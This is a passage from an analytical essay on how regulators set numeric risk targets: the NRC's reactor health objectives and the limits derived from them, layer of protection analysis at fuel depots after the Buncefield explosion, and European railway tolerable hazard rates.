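The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted a final one in August 1986. It contains two general goals. Nuclear plants should cause people "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. Two numeric objectives, which the NRC calls quantitative health objectives, say what this means:

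- For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of cancer death from all other causes.

The 1982 draft had averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles. Dose falls with distance, so that radius would have included many people with little exposure, which would have lowered the average and made the objective easier to meet. The ACRS supported the change to ten miles in 1985, but noted that the cancer objective limits individual risk and not societal risk, because it does not depend on how many people live nearby. The same is true of the objective for prompt deaths, so neither number measures the risk to society covered by the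 policy's second general goal.

The Commission chose 0.1 percent by judging what residents would mind. According to the NRC, it reasoned that people living or working near a plant would then have "no special concern" because of the plant. It also said that a larger increase in risk would not necessarily be significant. This gives more of a reason than HSE gave for its factor of ten between workers and the public, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose 0.1 percent rather than, say, 0.3 percent. The policy also cites no survey of how the neighbours felt.

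### Turning percentages into probabilities

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reconstructed the arithmetic for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American think tank that promotes advanced reactors. In the mid-1970s about 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, roughly half of them in motor vehicles. For cancer, the measured rate was 1.8 per 1,000, which the NRC rounded up to 2. A thousandth of each gives the two limits:

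**prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 1 in 2 million**

**cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 500,000**

Both are close to the one in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. If 10,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor, about 20 of them die each year of cancers with other causes, and a reactor exactly at its limit would add one death in 50 years. Nobody could detect that in the death records, so the only way to check whether a reactor meets the limit is to calculate its risk.

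A limit tied to background deaths should change when those deaths do. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 per 10,000 people in 2016 to 6.8 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the policy would therefore allow reactors to cause about a third more accidental deaths. White doubts that overdoses should be counted, since the policy refers to accidents to which people are "generally exposed". Cancer deaths fell from 2 per 1,000 people in 1999 to 1.4 in 2022. The NRC's fixed figure of 2 in a million is now 0.14 percent of the national cancer death rate, and about 0.22 percent of the rate among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, the lowest rate for any group White lists.

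White calls a background rate of 1.5 to 2 per 1,000 conservative because it covers every group. That seems backwards, since a higher background rate gives a looser limit. Still, the errors are small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of reactor risk.

### Core damage and large early release

Checking a plant directly against the health objectives means estimating how many people nearby would die in each possible accident, allowing for those who would evacuate in time. The ACRS told the NRC in 1996 that doing this routinely for each plant was impractical. The NRC instead uses two limits that concern only the plant, one on core damage and one on a large early release, which means that much of the radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

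To turn a health objective into a plant limit, the NRC's staff needed the chance that a nearby resident would die if an accident happened. They took it from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia that traced accidents from equipment failure to deaths outside the plant. In the worst early release they used, an average person within a mile had a 3 percent chance of prompt death. In the worst later release, after an evacuation, a person within ten miles had a 0.4 percent chance of eventually dying of cancer. The staff assumed that a single worst-case accident accounted for all of the risk and, for cancer, also that the containment fails whenever the core is damaged.

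The calculation then uses the general formula with one failure type. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 0.03 gives a permitted frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing 2 × 10⁻⁶ by 0.004 gives 5 × 10⁻⁴. The staff rounded both frequencies down.

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Chance of death, given the accident | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
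| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1.7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Working limit, per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 (large early release) | 1 in 10,000 (core damage) |
| Risk at the working limit | 60 percent of the objective | 20 percent of the objective |

The real margins are wider than the last row suggests. White lists the releases that contributed most to the risk at Surry, and the one behind the figure of 3 percent accounted for 8 percent of the prompt-death risk. The chance of death, averaged by frequency over the seven largest contributors, was about 1.1 percent. At that level, the prompt-death objective would permit a large early release about four times in 100,000 reactor-years. The release behind the cancer figure made up only 0.2 percent of the cancer risk because it was so improbable. The total risk of prompt death near Surry was about 3 percent of the objective,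 and the total cancer risk was roughly a thousandth of its objective. These figures come from one plant, and a reactor with a weaker containment or slower evacuation routes could have quite different conditional probabilities.

The two limits also have different origins. The staff proposed the limit for large early releases in 1997 as the value needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths. The core damage limit is older than the calculation that now supports it. The ACRS and the Atomic Industrial Forum had both proposed 1 in 10,000 before the health objectives existed, one because of what designers could demonstrate and the other because of how often the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island. The Surry figures show that this limit is strict enough to meet the cancer objective, but without the older number, a regulator could just as well have rounded 5 in 10,000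 down to 3 in 10,000.

The industry thought it could do better, and the Electric Power Research Institute and General Electric both set a design target of 1 in 100,000 for core damage in new reactors. In 1990 the Commission praised the target but declined to make it a requirement.

The NRC has also used these numbers more cautiously than aviation regulators use theirs. It said in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large to use them as licensing standards. In practice, its staff use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole are good enough, and whether a new safety measure is worth imposing on existing plants. Under guidance the staff drafted in 1997, the owner of a plant whose estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 should propose only modifications that lower it or leave it unchanged. The NRC compares the limits with mean estimates, which a few pessimistic possibilities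 can pull upwards, so they already reflect some of the uncertainty.

### Why nobody could define a large release

In the 1986 policy, the Commission also proposed, for further study by its staff, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not specify how much material would count as a large release.

In 1989 the staff suggested calling a release large if it could cause one early death outside the plant. The Commission accepted that the one-in-a-million guideline would be stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten. It asked for a definition based on the release alone, without reference to a particular site. After testing candidate releases on a representative site, the staff reported in May 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than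 the objectives.

The gap arises because the guideline counts any release that could kill even one person, whereas the objective averages the risk over everyone within a mile of the reactor. Suppose that 1,000 people live within that mile and a release is just large enough to kill one of them. The average resident's chance of dying in that accident is 1 in 1,000. If the accident happens once in a million years, the resident's yearly risk is one in a billion, which is 1/500 of the objective. Even Surry's worst early release, at the same frequency, would produce a risk only 1/17 of the objective.

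The ACRS argued that a definition that kept the figure of one in a million would replace the health objectives with a much stricter policy that nobody had decided to adopt, and that one that agreed with the objectives would be redundant. The Commission ended the work in June 1993. For operating reactors, the staff proposed to rely on the core damage limit and a 1 in 10 chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these allow a containment failure once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the abandoned guideline would have allowed a large release. The sentence about one in a million is still in the policy statement, which the NRC says has not changed since 1986.

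### The limit against the record

Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. At the American limit, about two cases of core damage would be expected in that time. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, or about 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. When the expected number is two, three or more accidents would happen by chance about a third of the time. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.5 that would be expected at the limit. Neither comparison shows whether reactors are better or worse than the limit.

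The result depends on how one counts. Counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately gives five damaged cores and a rate of 2.5 in 10,000. Reactors at the limit would have about a 5 percent chance of producing five or more damaged cores if the failures were independent, but one tsunami disabled the power and cooling for all three Fukushima reactors. Including smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the number of accidents to six. The record also mixes designs and regulators, and the American limit never applied to the reactors at Chernobyl or Fukushima.

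Fukushima exposed a weakness in measuring risk per reactor-year, which treats each reactor separately even though an earthquake or flood can strike every reactor on a site. In its guidelines, the NRC tells analysts to include external events where they have the information, but to supplement the numbers with qualitative judgement because the uncertainties are so large. An estimate well below 1 in 10,000 may therefore be accurate for failures of pumps and valves but miss the event that causes the next accident.

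### Contaminated land and sabotage

Radiation from the Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. The health objectives are based only on deaths, so they leave out this displacement. By their measure, an evacuation that prevents deaths makes an accident less severe, however long people have to stay away.

The regulators knew about this gap from the start. In 1980 the ACRS discussed the loss of an aquifer or of rich farmland but proposed no limit, because it had no sound basis for choosing one. In 1985 a steering group of NRC staff recommended that the goals count only the economic value of such losses, because the rest was too difficult to quantify. In 2000 the staff acknowledged that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but advised against one because their models could not reliably predict contamination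 far from a plant.

After Fukushima, the staff gave the Commission the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage outside the plant, and most of the ACRS supported it. In March 2013 the Commission decided instead to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits. The omission had begun as a measurement problem, but it became a matter of policy when the Commission said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as protecting health and safety.

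The Commission left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material for a different reason, saying in 1983 that there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". An attacker, unlike a failing valve, picks the time and the target and can adapt to the defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attempt. Deliberate misuse of AI raises the same difficulty. The Commission promised to do everything necessary to keep such risks very low, and relied on security rules for this. The 0.1 percent therefore covers only accidents and normal operation. The ACRS had listed sabotage among its reasons for doubting very low estimates of fuel melting. If the estimated chance of core damage is one in ten million, sabotage, which the estimate leaves out, could easily be the larger danger.

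### Part 53 and the proposals of 2026

For almost forty years the health objectives were policy, not law. Part 53, a set of licensing rules that Congress ordered in 2019 for new kinds of reactor, nearly made them law. The core damage limit suits these designs badly. It isn't clear, for example, what core damage would mean in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The health objectives apply to any design, and the NRC's staff made them a requirement in their drafts. White objected that this would in effect require every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where a simpler analysis could show that a plant was safe. The commissioners rejected the requirement and told the staff to let applicants propose their own measure of risk.

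They approved the final rule on 26 March 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. For design-basis accidents, the standard accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, the rule sets a dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). That is the whole-body dose that defined a serious accident in 1973. For all other accidents, section 53.220 (in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires an applicant to analyse the risk to the public using a "comprehensive risk metric" and an objective to go with it.

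The rule does not specify the objective. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) states that Part 53 "does not require the use of" the health objectives, which are one acceptable approach, and that applicants may propose others. One commenter had asked for specific numbers, and another wanted the health objectives in the rule, arguing that leaving them out put efficiency ahead of human health. The NRC rejected both requests, answering that applicants need flexibility and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

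Many applicants will probably still use the old figures. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 tests a design's total risk against the same figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. It also plots each type of accident on a graph of frequency against dose, which is Farmer's idea with a different measure of consequence. An applicant who prefers another number will have to persuade the NRC that it provides an appropriate level of safety, and the health objectives are the obvious comparison.

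In mid-2026, the NRC proposed further changes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule responding to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The rule would define "design basis" and "beyond design basis" events, and draft guidance would set thresholds for sorting accidents into categories and specify how thoroughly to assess each. Applicants could propose risk-based criteria in place of existing prescriptive ones. Plant owners could also use calculated risk to show that a modification makes an accident at most minimally more likely.

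The NRC has long preferred thinly populated sites, which limits the number of people an accident could harm. The proposed rule would keep that preference but allow a reactor in a more densely populated area if an assessment of societal risks and benefits justified it. An applicant could not take a limit for that assessment from the 1986 health objectives, because they cover only the risk to an average individual, not the number of people harmed. The NRC says it will develop guidance on how to compare the risks and benefits.

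## Process plants: the gap between existing and tolerable risk

Operators of refineries, chemical works and fuel depots usually ask a narrower question than reactor regulators. A storage tank, for example, already has a gauge, an alarm and someone watching it, and the operator wants to know how reliable one more protective device has to be. Many use layer of protection analysis, which takes one accident scenario at a time and derives the new device's target from the risk that remains after the existing protections.

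### The calculation

The analysis starts with an initiating event, a failure or mistake that would lead to the accident if nothing intervened, such as sending a fuel delivery to a nearly full tank. An independent protection layer is anything that can stop the accident without relying on equipment or people involved in the initiating event or in another layer. Analysts give each layer a probability of failure on demand. They also estimate the probability that a spill would hurt anyone, since the fuel has to ignite and someone has to be nearby.

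**accident frequency = initiating events per year × failure probability of each layer × probability of each condition**

Dividing this frequency by the tolerable one gives the required risk reduction factor, which is how many times rarer the new device must make the accident.

Suppose delivery errors that could overfill a petrol tank happen 0.1 times a year. The operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10. The chance that the spill ignites is 0.5, and so is the chance that someone is close enough to be killed. The company tolerates one such death in 100,000 years.

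**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 per year, or once in 400 years**

**0.0025 / 0.00001 = 250**

An automatic shut-off valve would therefore have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 250.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers usually place a factor of 250 in one of four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), rather than specify the exact number. The bands come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment. IEC 61511 is the commission's version for process plants.

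| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shut-off valve needs SIL 2. The demand figures apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the hourly figures apply to those it needs more often or continuously. IEC (2003), the process-plant standard, describes single functions at SIL 4 as rare and tells designers to consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection first. Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Concepts and Requirements*, give SIL 3 as the highest level that process plants use for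 low-demand functions, such as isolating an oil well.

Little is documented about why the bands are powers of ten. When an engineer asked how the committee had chosen the hourly figures, Ladkin replied that there was no theoretical reason for powers of ten and that the numbers came from aviation regulations. The ends of the hourly scale, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, match the aviation limits for major and catastrophic failure conditions. But each aviation limit differs from the next by a factor of 100, while the SILs differ by a factor of 10, so the aviation regulations explain the ends of the scale better than the steps between them.

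Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, explains how the hourly and per-demand figures are related. A year is roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 demand in 10 fails about once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the hourly figures by 10,000 therefore gives the per-demand figures.

The two scales are easy to confuse, and Redmill does so in an example. In it, equipment fails dangerously at a rate of 1 in 100 per hour and the tolerable rate is 1 in a billion per hour, so the protection must reduce the rate by a factor of ten million. Redmill writes this factor as 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and concludes that SIL 2 is enough, but a factor of ten million is a hundred times the largest reduction that SIL 4 covers.

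SILs did not originally include failure rates. According to Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, HSE introduced SILs for programmable systems because people thought that systematic failures, especially in software, could not be treated as probabilities. A SIL described how carefully to develop the software, and IEC 61508 later added the failure rates. Bishop sees no technical basis for assuming that the development methods listed for a SIL will achieve its failure rate. He estimated that one 200,000-line program, developed to SIL 1, would run for at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

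The borrowed numbers matter less here than in aviation, where an airliner's 10⁻⁹ is the requirement itself. A plant's requirement comes from the company's tolerable frequency, and the bands only classify the result. The weak points are that frequency and the other inputs.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. According to *Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, the tank had a level gauge for staff to watch and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, as it had repeatedly before, and the switch was in the wrong position to work. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) puts the overflow at 250,000 litres. The vapour exploded, fire engulfed 20 tanks, and 40 people were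 injured, but nobody died. Before the accident, people had believed that the worst an overfill could cause was a fire inside the bund, the walled area around a tank.

Before this overfill, staff had been working around a faulty gauge, and the contractor who maintained the switch didn't understand how it worked. Component failure data would not have captured either problem, and multiplying plausible failure probabilities for the gauge and the switch would have made the overfill look very unlikely.

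The official investigators recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. A task group from industry and the regulators proposed using layer of protection analysis to choose the SIL, and sites had until June 2007 to complete their assessments, according to UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators. The regulators checked a sample of the assessments and found some fundamental errors.

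The fullest account of those errors is *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, by Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) of HSE's laboratory. They examined seven analyses in detail and tabulated the figures from 15. They worked only from the documents companies had submitted, so they could not always tell whether an unusual figure reflected an unusual site.

| Input | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
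|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year, all types | 0.000235 | 11.8 | 50,000 |
| Probability of ignition | 0.03 | 0.9 | 30 |
| All conditions multiplied together | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 170 |
| All protection layers multiplied together | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Tolerable frequency per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |

The range for all conditions leaves out one probability of death, which the review gives as 10. This is apparently a misprint, because the other figures for that site are consistent only with a value of 1.

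Some of the variation reflects real differences between sites. The lowest ignition probability was for kerosene, which is much harder to ignite than petrol, and some tanks received far more deliveries than others. But these differences cannot explain the range in initiating event frequencies. The highest, about one potential overfill a month, was for a tank with 192 deliveries a year, and the lowest, one in more than 4,000 years, was for a tank with 14. Per delivery, the two still differ by a factor of about 3,600. Chambers and colleagues thought the low figure was too low and the high one possibly too cautious.

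The company with the low figure had split each initiating event into steps and multiplied their probabilities. For a ship arriving with too much fuel, it multiplied 14 deliveries a year by a 0.001 chance that the ship carried more than its papers showed, a 0.001 chance that an outside inspector missed this, and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator missed it too, which gives one such event in about 700,000 years. After including all the initiating events and conditions, the company estimated an accident frequency of about 2 in 10 million per year before accounting for either of its alarms. This was already below its limit of one in a million, so taken literally, the calculation meant that the tank needed no alarms.

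Many of the inputs came from outside the sites. All 15 analyses used figures from tables in IEC 61511 without enough justification. One also used fictitious human error probabilities from the task group's worked example, which were only meant to demonstrate the method. Another took an ignition probability of 0.08 for petrol from a study of blowouts on offshore platforms. Chambers and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because a large enough vapour cloud drifting in suitable weather will probably reach an ignition source. In the worked example above, replacing 0.5 with 0.08 would reduce the required factor from 250 to 40, and the valve would need only SIL 1.

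### Whose tolerable frequency

The standards leave companies and their regulators to set the tolerable frequency. Thirteen of the 15 analyses used one in a million per year, the figure that HSE calls broadly acceptable in its tolerability scheme. The other two used 1 in 100,000 and 3 in 100,000.

The thirteen agree less than they appear to, because HSE's figure is for the total risk to one person, and many of the analyses did not make clear whether they applied it to the whole site or to one accident at one tank. If a worker is exposed to 20 scenarios that each just meet a limit of one in a million, the worker's total risk is 20 in a million. One company reduced its target tenfold to allow for other risks. Another stated that any risk between one in a million and one in a thousand was tolerable if it was as low as reasonably practicable, a range wide enough to change the result by three SILs.

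The two higher figures had other problems. The company using 3 in 100,000 had taken it from guidance on accidents that kill one to ten people, but applied it to a single death. The company using 1 in 100,000 expected that an explosion could kill 50 people outside the site. Chambers and colleagues thought this case also needed a limit on societal risk, and probably a more detailed method.

### Layers that were not independent

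Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the initiating event in the worked example is the gauge failing, and the alarm relies on the same gauge. The alarm would then fail every time, so its failure probability would be 1 instead of 0.1. The required factor would rise to 2,500, which is SIL 3.

Many of the 15 analyses failed to show that their layers were independent:

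- At one site, the gauge's alarm and the supposedly independent high-level alarm ran through the same industrial computer.
- At another, the same control-room operator apparently had to respond to both alarms.
- Several sites counted an alarm as a layer without including the valve that someone would have to close.

Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarms that each required a person to act, and only four had a second layer that closed the valve automatically.

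Analysts also counted the same condition more than once. Some used low staffing to justify a low chance that anyone would be nearby, and then used it again to justify a low chance that anyone would die. If each probability is 0.1, multiplying them lowers the estimated risk a hundredfold, when the evidence supports only a tenfold reduction.

IEC 61511 limits some of this optimism. Analysts must claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard, even if its failure data support a higher one. Several analyses used higher factors anyway.

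In 2009 a group from industry and the regulators published detailed guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, and HSE asked companies for new analyses. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) found more supporting evidence in these than in the first analyses, but many of the same mistakes. In one analysis, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the tank level. The analysts gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. But two people who work together can easily share an assumption or rely on each other, so a second check may add little or nothing. HSE's specialists also considered 1 in 1,000 very low even for one operator. One engineer could not say where the company's error probabilities came from, only that they had always used them.

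### Whether the errors changed the decisions

Chambers and colleagues recalculated one analysis with values they considered more realistic. The required factor rose from about 380 to 8,000, which moved the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. They still concluded only that the site needed at least SIL 2, and noted that its analysts might have been too cautious about human error in the initiating events.

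Across all the sites, the calculations had surprisingly little influence on the choice of SIL. The review's summary table shows 12 sites with a gap to close, with required factors from 1.6 to about 1,900. Eleven of the 12 have a target of SIL 2, although only two of the calculated factors were in that band. Some reasons for the mismatch are legitimate, such as when a new system replaced an existing alarm and had to make up for its loss. The factors in the review's text also differ from those in its table for three sites. For one of them, the factor is 1.6 in the table and about 330 in the text. With the text's figures, four of the factors would be in the SIL 2 band. Even so, the consultants seem to have been aiming for SIL 2 regardless of the calculated factor. In one case, Chambers and colleagues weren't sure why a consultant had recommended SIL 2 when the figures required only SIL 1, and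 assumed that uncertainty about the data was part of the reason.

They treated this as a point in the industry's favour. They thought it sensible that most of the consultants had recommended better protection, given the problems with the inputs, and they blamed the errors on poor data, training and procedures, not on the method. *The Buncefield (U.K.) Fire and Explosion* (Gowland, 2009) also proposed improving the method. At HSE's request, the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, led a group of companies and regulators that recommended common practice on target frequencies, initiating events and conditions.

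The method can also tolerate moderate errors. For a factor of 250, the SIL 2 rating still holds if the true value is up to two and a half times lower or four times higher. IEC defends numeric SILs as an objective way to compare alternative designs. That use is less demanding because when an engineer compares two shut-off systems for the same tank, the ignition probability is the same in both calculations and cancels out.

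These defences are weaker when a company uses the absolute result to decide that it needs no further protection. Three of the 15 analyses led to that conclusion. One was the analysis that estimated less than one overfill in 4,000 years, and Chambers and colleagues wanted its frequencies verified in detail.

A regulator could avoid the calculation by prescribing a SIL for each type of function. Lundteigen and Rausand list this approach, known as minimum SIL requirements, as one used in the Norwegian petroleum industry. If Britain had required SIL 2 for every large fuel tank, most of the 15 sites would have had the same target, and no company could have lowered it by choosing a convenient ignition probability. The extra expense would have fallen on lower-risk sites, such as those storing kerosene, which is unlikely to cause an explosion like the one at Buncefield.

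## Railway signalling: tolerable hazard rates

The fuel depot operators estimated their own risks and then chose equipment to match, whereas European railways split this work between two organisations. The railway sets a limit on how often each dangerous state of the signalling may occur, and the equipment supplier designs the equipment to stay within it. Engineers call this limit a tolerable hazard rate and usually state it per hour.

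### Who does what

*Railway applications* (2007), technical report CLC/TR 50451 from the European electrical standards committee CENELEC, describes how to set and apply tolerable hazard rates. The railway defines how it will operate, lists the hazards, derives a tolerable rate for each and checks that the resulting risk is acceptable. The supplier then designs the system, traces the causes of each hazard and divides the hazard's rate among the functions that could produce it. Bands like those used in process plants convert each function's share into a safety integrity level (SIL). The national safety authority must approve both the railway's and the supplier's work.

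This division saves work, because the railway can do its analysis once while suppliers repeat theirs for each new design. The drawback is that the supplier receives a rate without the operating assumptions behind it. When the German railway applied the procedure to a pilot line, it had to work closely with its supplier to match the rates to a real product.

The standards don't set a tolerable rate. *EN 50126-2:2017*, the current European standard on the subject, expressly defines no targets for particular applications, and CENELEC leaves the criteria to national or European law. Railways have three main ways to set one.

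### At least as safe as the old system

French engineers call the first method GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". A new system must carry no more total risk than the one it replaces. "Globally" means that the new system may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

Suppose a railway has 500 level crossings of an old type, and they recorded four failures to warn road users in 20 years. The crossings ran for 87.6 million hours in total, so the rate is about 4.6 failures per 100 million hours. Any new type has to match that rate. With only four events, though, the true rate could easily be a quarter of that figure or two and a half times as high.

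CENELEC also allows a comparison based on calculating how often the existing design can be expected to fail. *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (Jovicic, 2009) lists a German case in which existing equipment was the reference for new electronic interlockings, the systems that stop signallers from setting conflicting routes. Engineers who use this method assume, as Starr did when he used accident records, that the old level of risk was satisfactory.

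### Minimum endogenous mortality

The second method starts from death rates, as the American reactor goals did. Global Railway Review describes it as a limit on the risk to an individual. In the version that the 1999 edition of EN 50126 made familiar, the starting point is the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children aged 5 to 15 in industrial countries. The standard puts it at 2 in 10,000 per year. A single technical system may add no more than 5 percent:

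**2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ per year, or 1 in 100,000**

The usual justification for the 5 percent is that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. If all 20 used their full allowance, they would double the child's risk of death. The resulting limit for each system is 20 times the American limit for prompt deaths near a reactor and 10 times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The percentage affects the limit more than the choice of the healthiest age group does. The American limit is lower, even though it starts from a higher death rate, because it allows only 0.1 percent of that rate.

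A yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, spread over all 8,760 hours of the year, is about 1.1 in a billion per hour. This is close to the aviation figure, but it measures deaths of one person, while the aviation figure measures failures of one aircraft. For a passenger who travels 500 hours a year, the same yearly risk allows 2 in 100 million per hour of travel. To turn either hourly risk of death into a hazard rate, the railway has to work out how often a hazard kills someone.

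### Calculating the risk at a level crossing

The third method does this explicitly. For a person who regularly drives over a level crossing, the hazard is that the crossing is open to the road when a train is near. The yearly risk is:

**crossings per year × hazard rate × duration of the hazard × probability of a collision × probability of death**

The hazard rate multiplied by the duration gives the chance that the crossing is in its dangerous state when the driver arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident drives over it 500 times a year and that a failure lasts an hour before staff intervene. A car that uses the failed crossing has a 1 in 50 chance of being hit, and a collision kills the driver 1 time in 5. If the railway tolerates a risk of one in a million per year from this source, the tolerable hazard rate is:

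**10⁻⁶ / (500 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.2) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour**

A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is one failure in about 230 years. The supplier then has to meet this rate. CENELEC's sample fault tree for a level crossing limits each of five kinds of failure to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which adds up to exactly this rate. The five are loss of power, late or missing activation, failure of the controller, failure of the roadside warnings, and a return to the open position when the crossing should stay closed.

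The roadside warnings consist of lights and barriers, and drivers get no warning only if both fail. CENELEC allows each a failure rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 70 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ for the pair. If the two fail independently, the rate at which both are out of action is twice the product of their rates, multiplied by the average time that a failure goes unnoticed. To meet the limit for the pair, that time has to be about 1,000 hours (six weeks) or less. Six weeks seems a long time for nobody to notice a barrier that stays up, so a real crossing would probably have a lower rate.

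A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to SIL 2 in the railway standards. On its own, a limit of 7 × 10⁻⁶ would correspond to SIL 1, but CENELEC's procedure assigns the lights and barriers the same level as the function they serve. Otherwise a supplier could split a function between two cheap devices and develop both less carefully.

### One list of hazards, two sets of rates

The methods can give very different answers for the same equipment. The European Train Control System (ETCS) sets how fast and how far each train may safely go, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. In 2005 a group of railways introducing ETCS agreed on a list of 29 hazards but not on tolerable rates for them. *Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis for Interoperability* (EEIG ERTMS Users Group, 2005) gives a German and a British set of rates as examples.

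The Germans calculated theirs. From accident statistics they took a tolerable risk, for the train control system, of 0.23 deaths per billion passenger-hours. They used 70 percent of it, because the pilot line did not need every function, and then 10 percent of that for random failures and handling errors. They divided the remainder equally among 13 hazards:

**0.23 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.7 × 0.1 / 13 = 1.24 × 10⁻¹² per passenger-hour for each hazard**

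Finally, the Germans divided by the chance that a passenger would die in the worst accident the hazard could cause. For most hazards this was 1 in 100 at 200 km/h, which gives a tolerable rate of 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At 40 km/h it was 4 in 10,000, so the tolerable rate was 25 times higher. They assumed that every hazard leads to an accident, so the real risk should be lower.

The British looked at what the equipment could achieve and what drivers and signallers would do if it failed.

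| Hazard | German rate per hour, at 200 km/h | British rate per hour | British reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train wrongly authorised to move | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | The highest level of safety realistically attainable |
| Permission to proceed not withdrawn in time in an emergency | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | Staff also use voice radio, and a stricter limit would make the data link much more expensive |
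| Speed limit of the route not enforced | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ up to 25 percent over the limit, 10⁻⁹ beyond that | Drivers know the route and are unlikely to speed excessively |
| Speed limit at track works not enforced | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | The hazard concerns only track workers |

For an emergency stop, the British tolerable hazard rate is about 800,000 times the German one. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the Germans set aside nine tenths of the tolerable risk before calculating and did not count voice radio as reducing the risk. The German rate for track works, one failure in 70 million years, is hard to take literally. The Germans reached it because they put the chance of death in such an accident at 77 percent.

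The railways accepted in a companion document, the EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Justification Report for the Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis* (2005), that a hazard rate is not a measure of risk. They wrote that a rate cannot support a statement about safety without its derivation, the size of the system it covers and the period it refers to. They also warned that the national differences could stop one country from accepting another's trains.

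### The European design targets

European legislation dealt with the disagreement by leaving the choice of method open and limiting what one country could require of equipment approved in another. Under the European Union's common safety method, whoever proposes a significant change to a railway may follow an established code of practice, compare the change with a similar existing system, or estimate the risk explicitly. Van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that the method presumes the current situation is safe.

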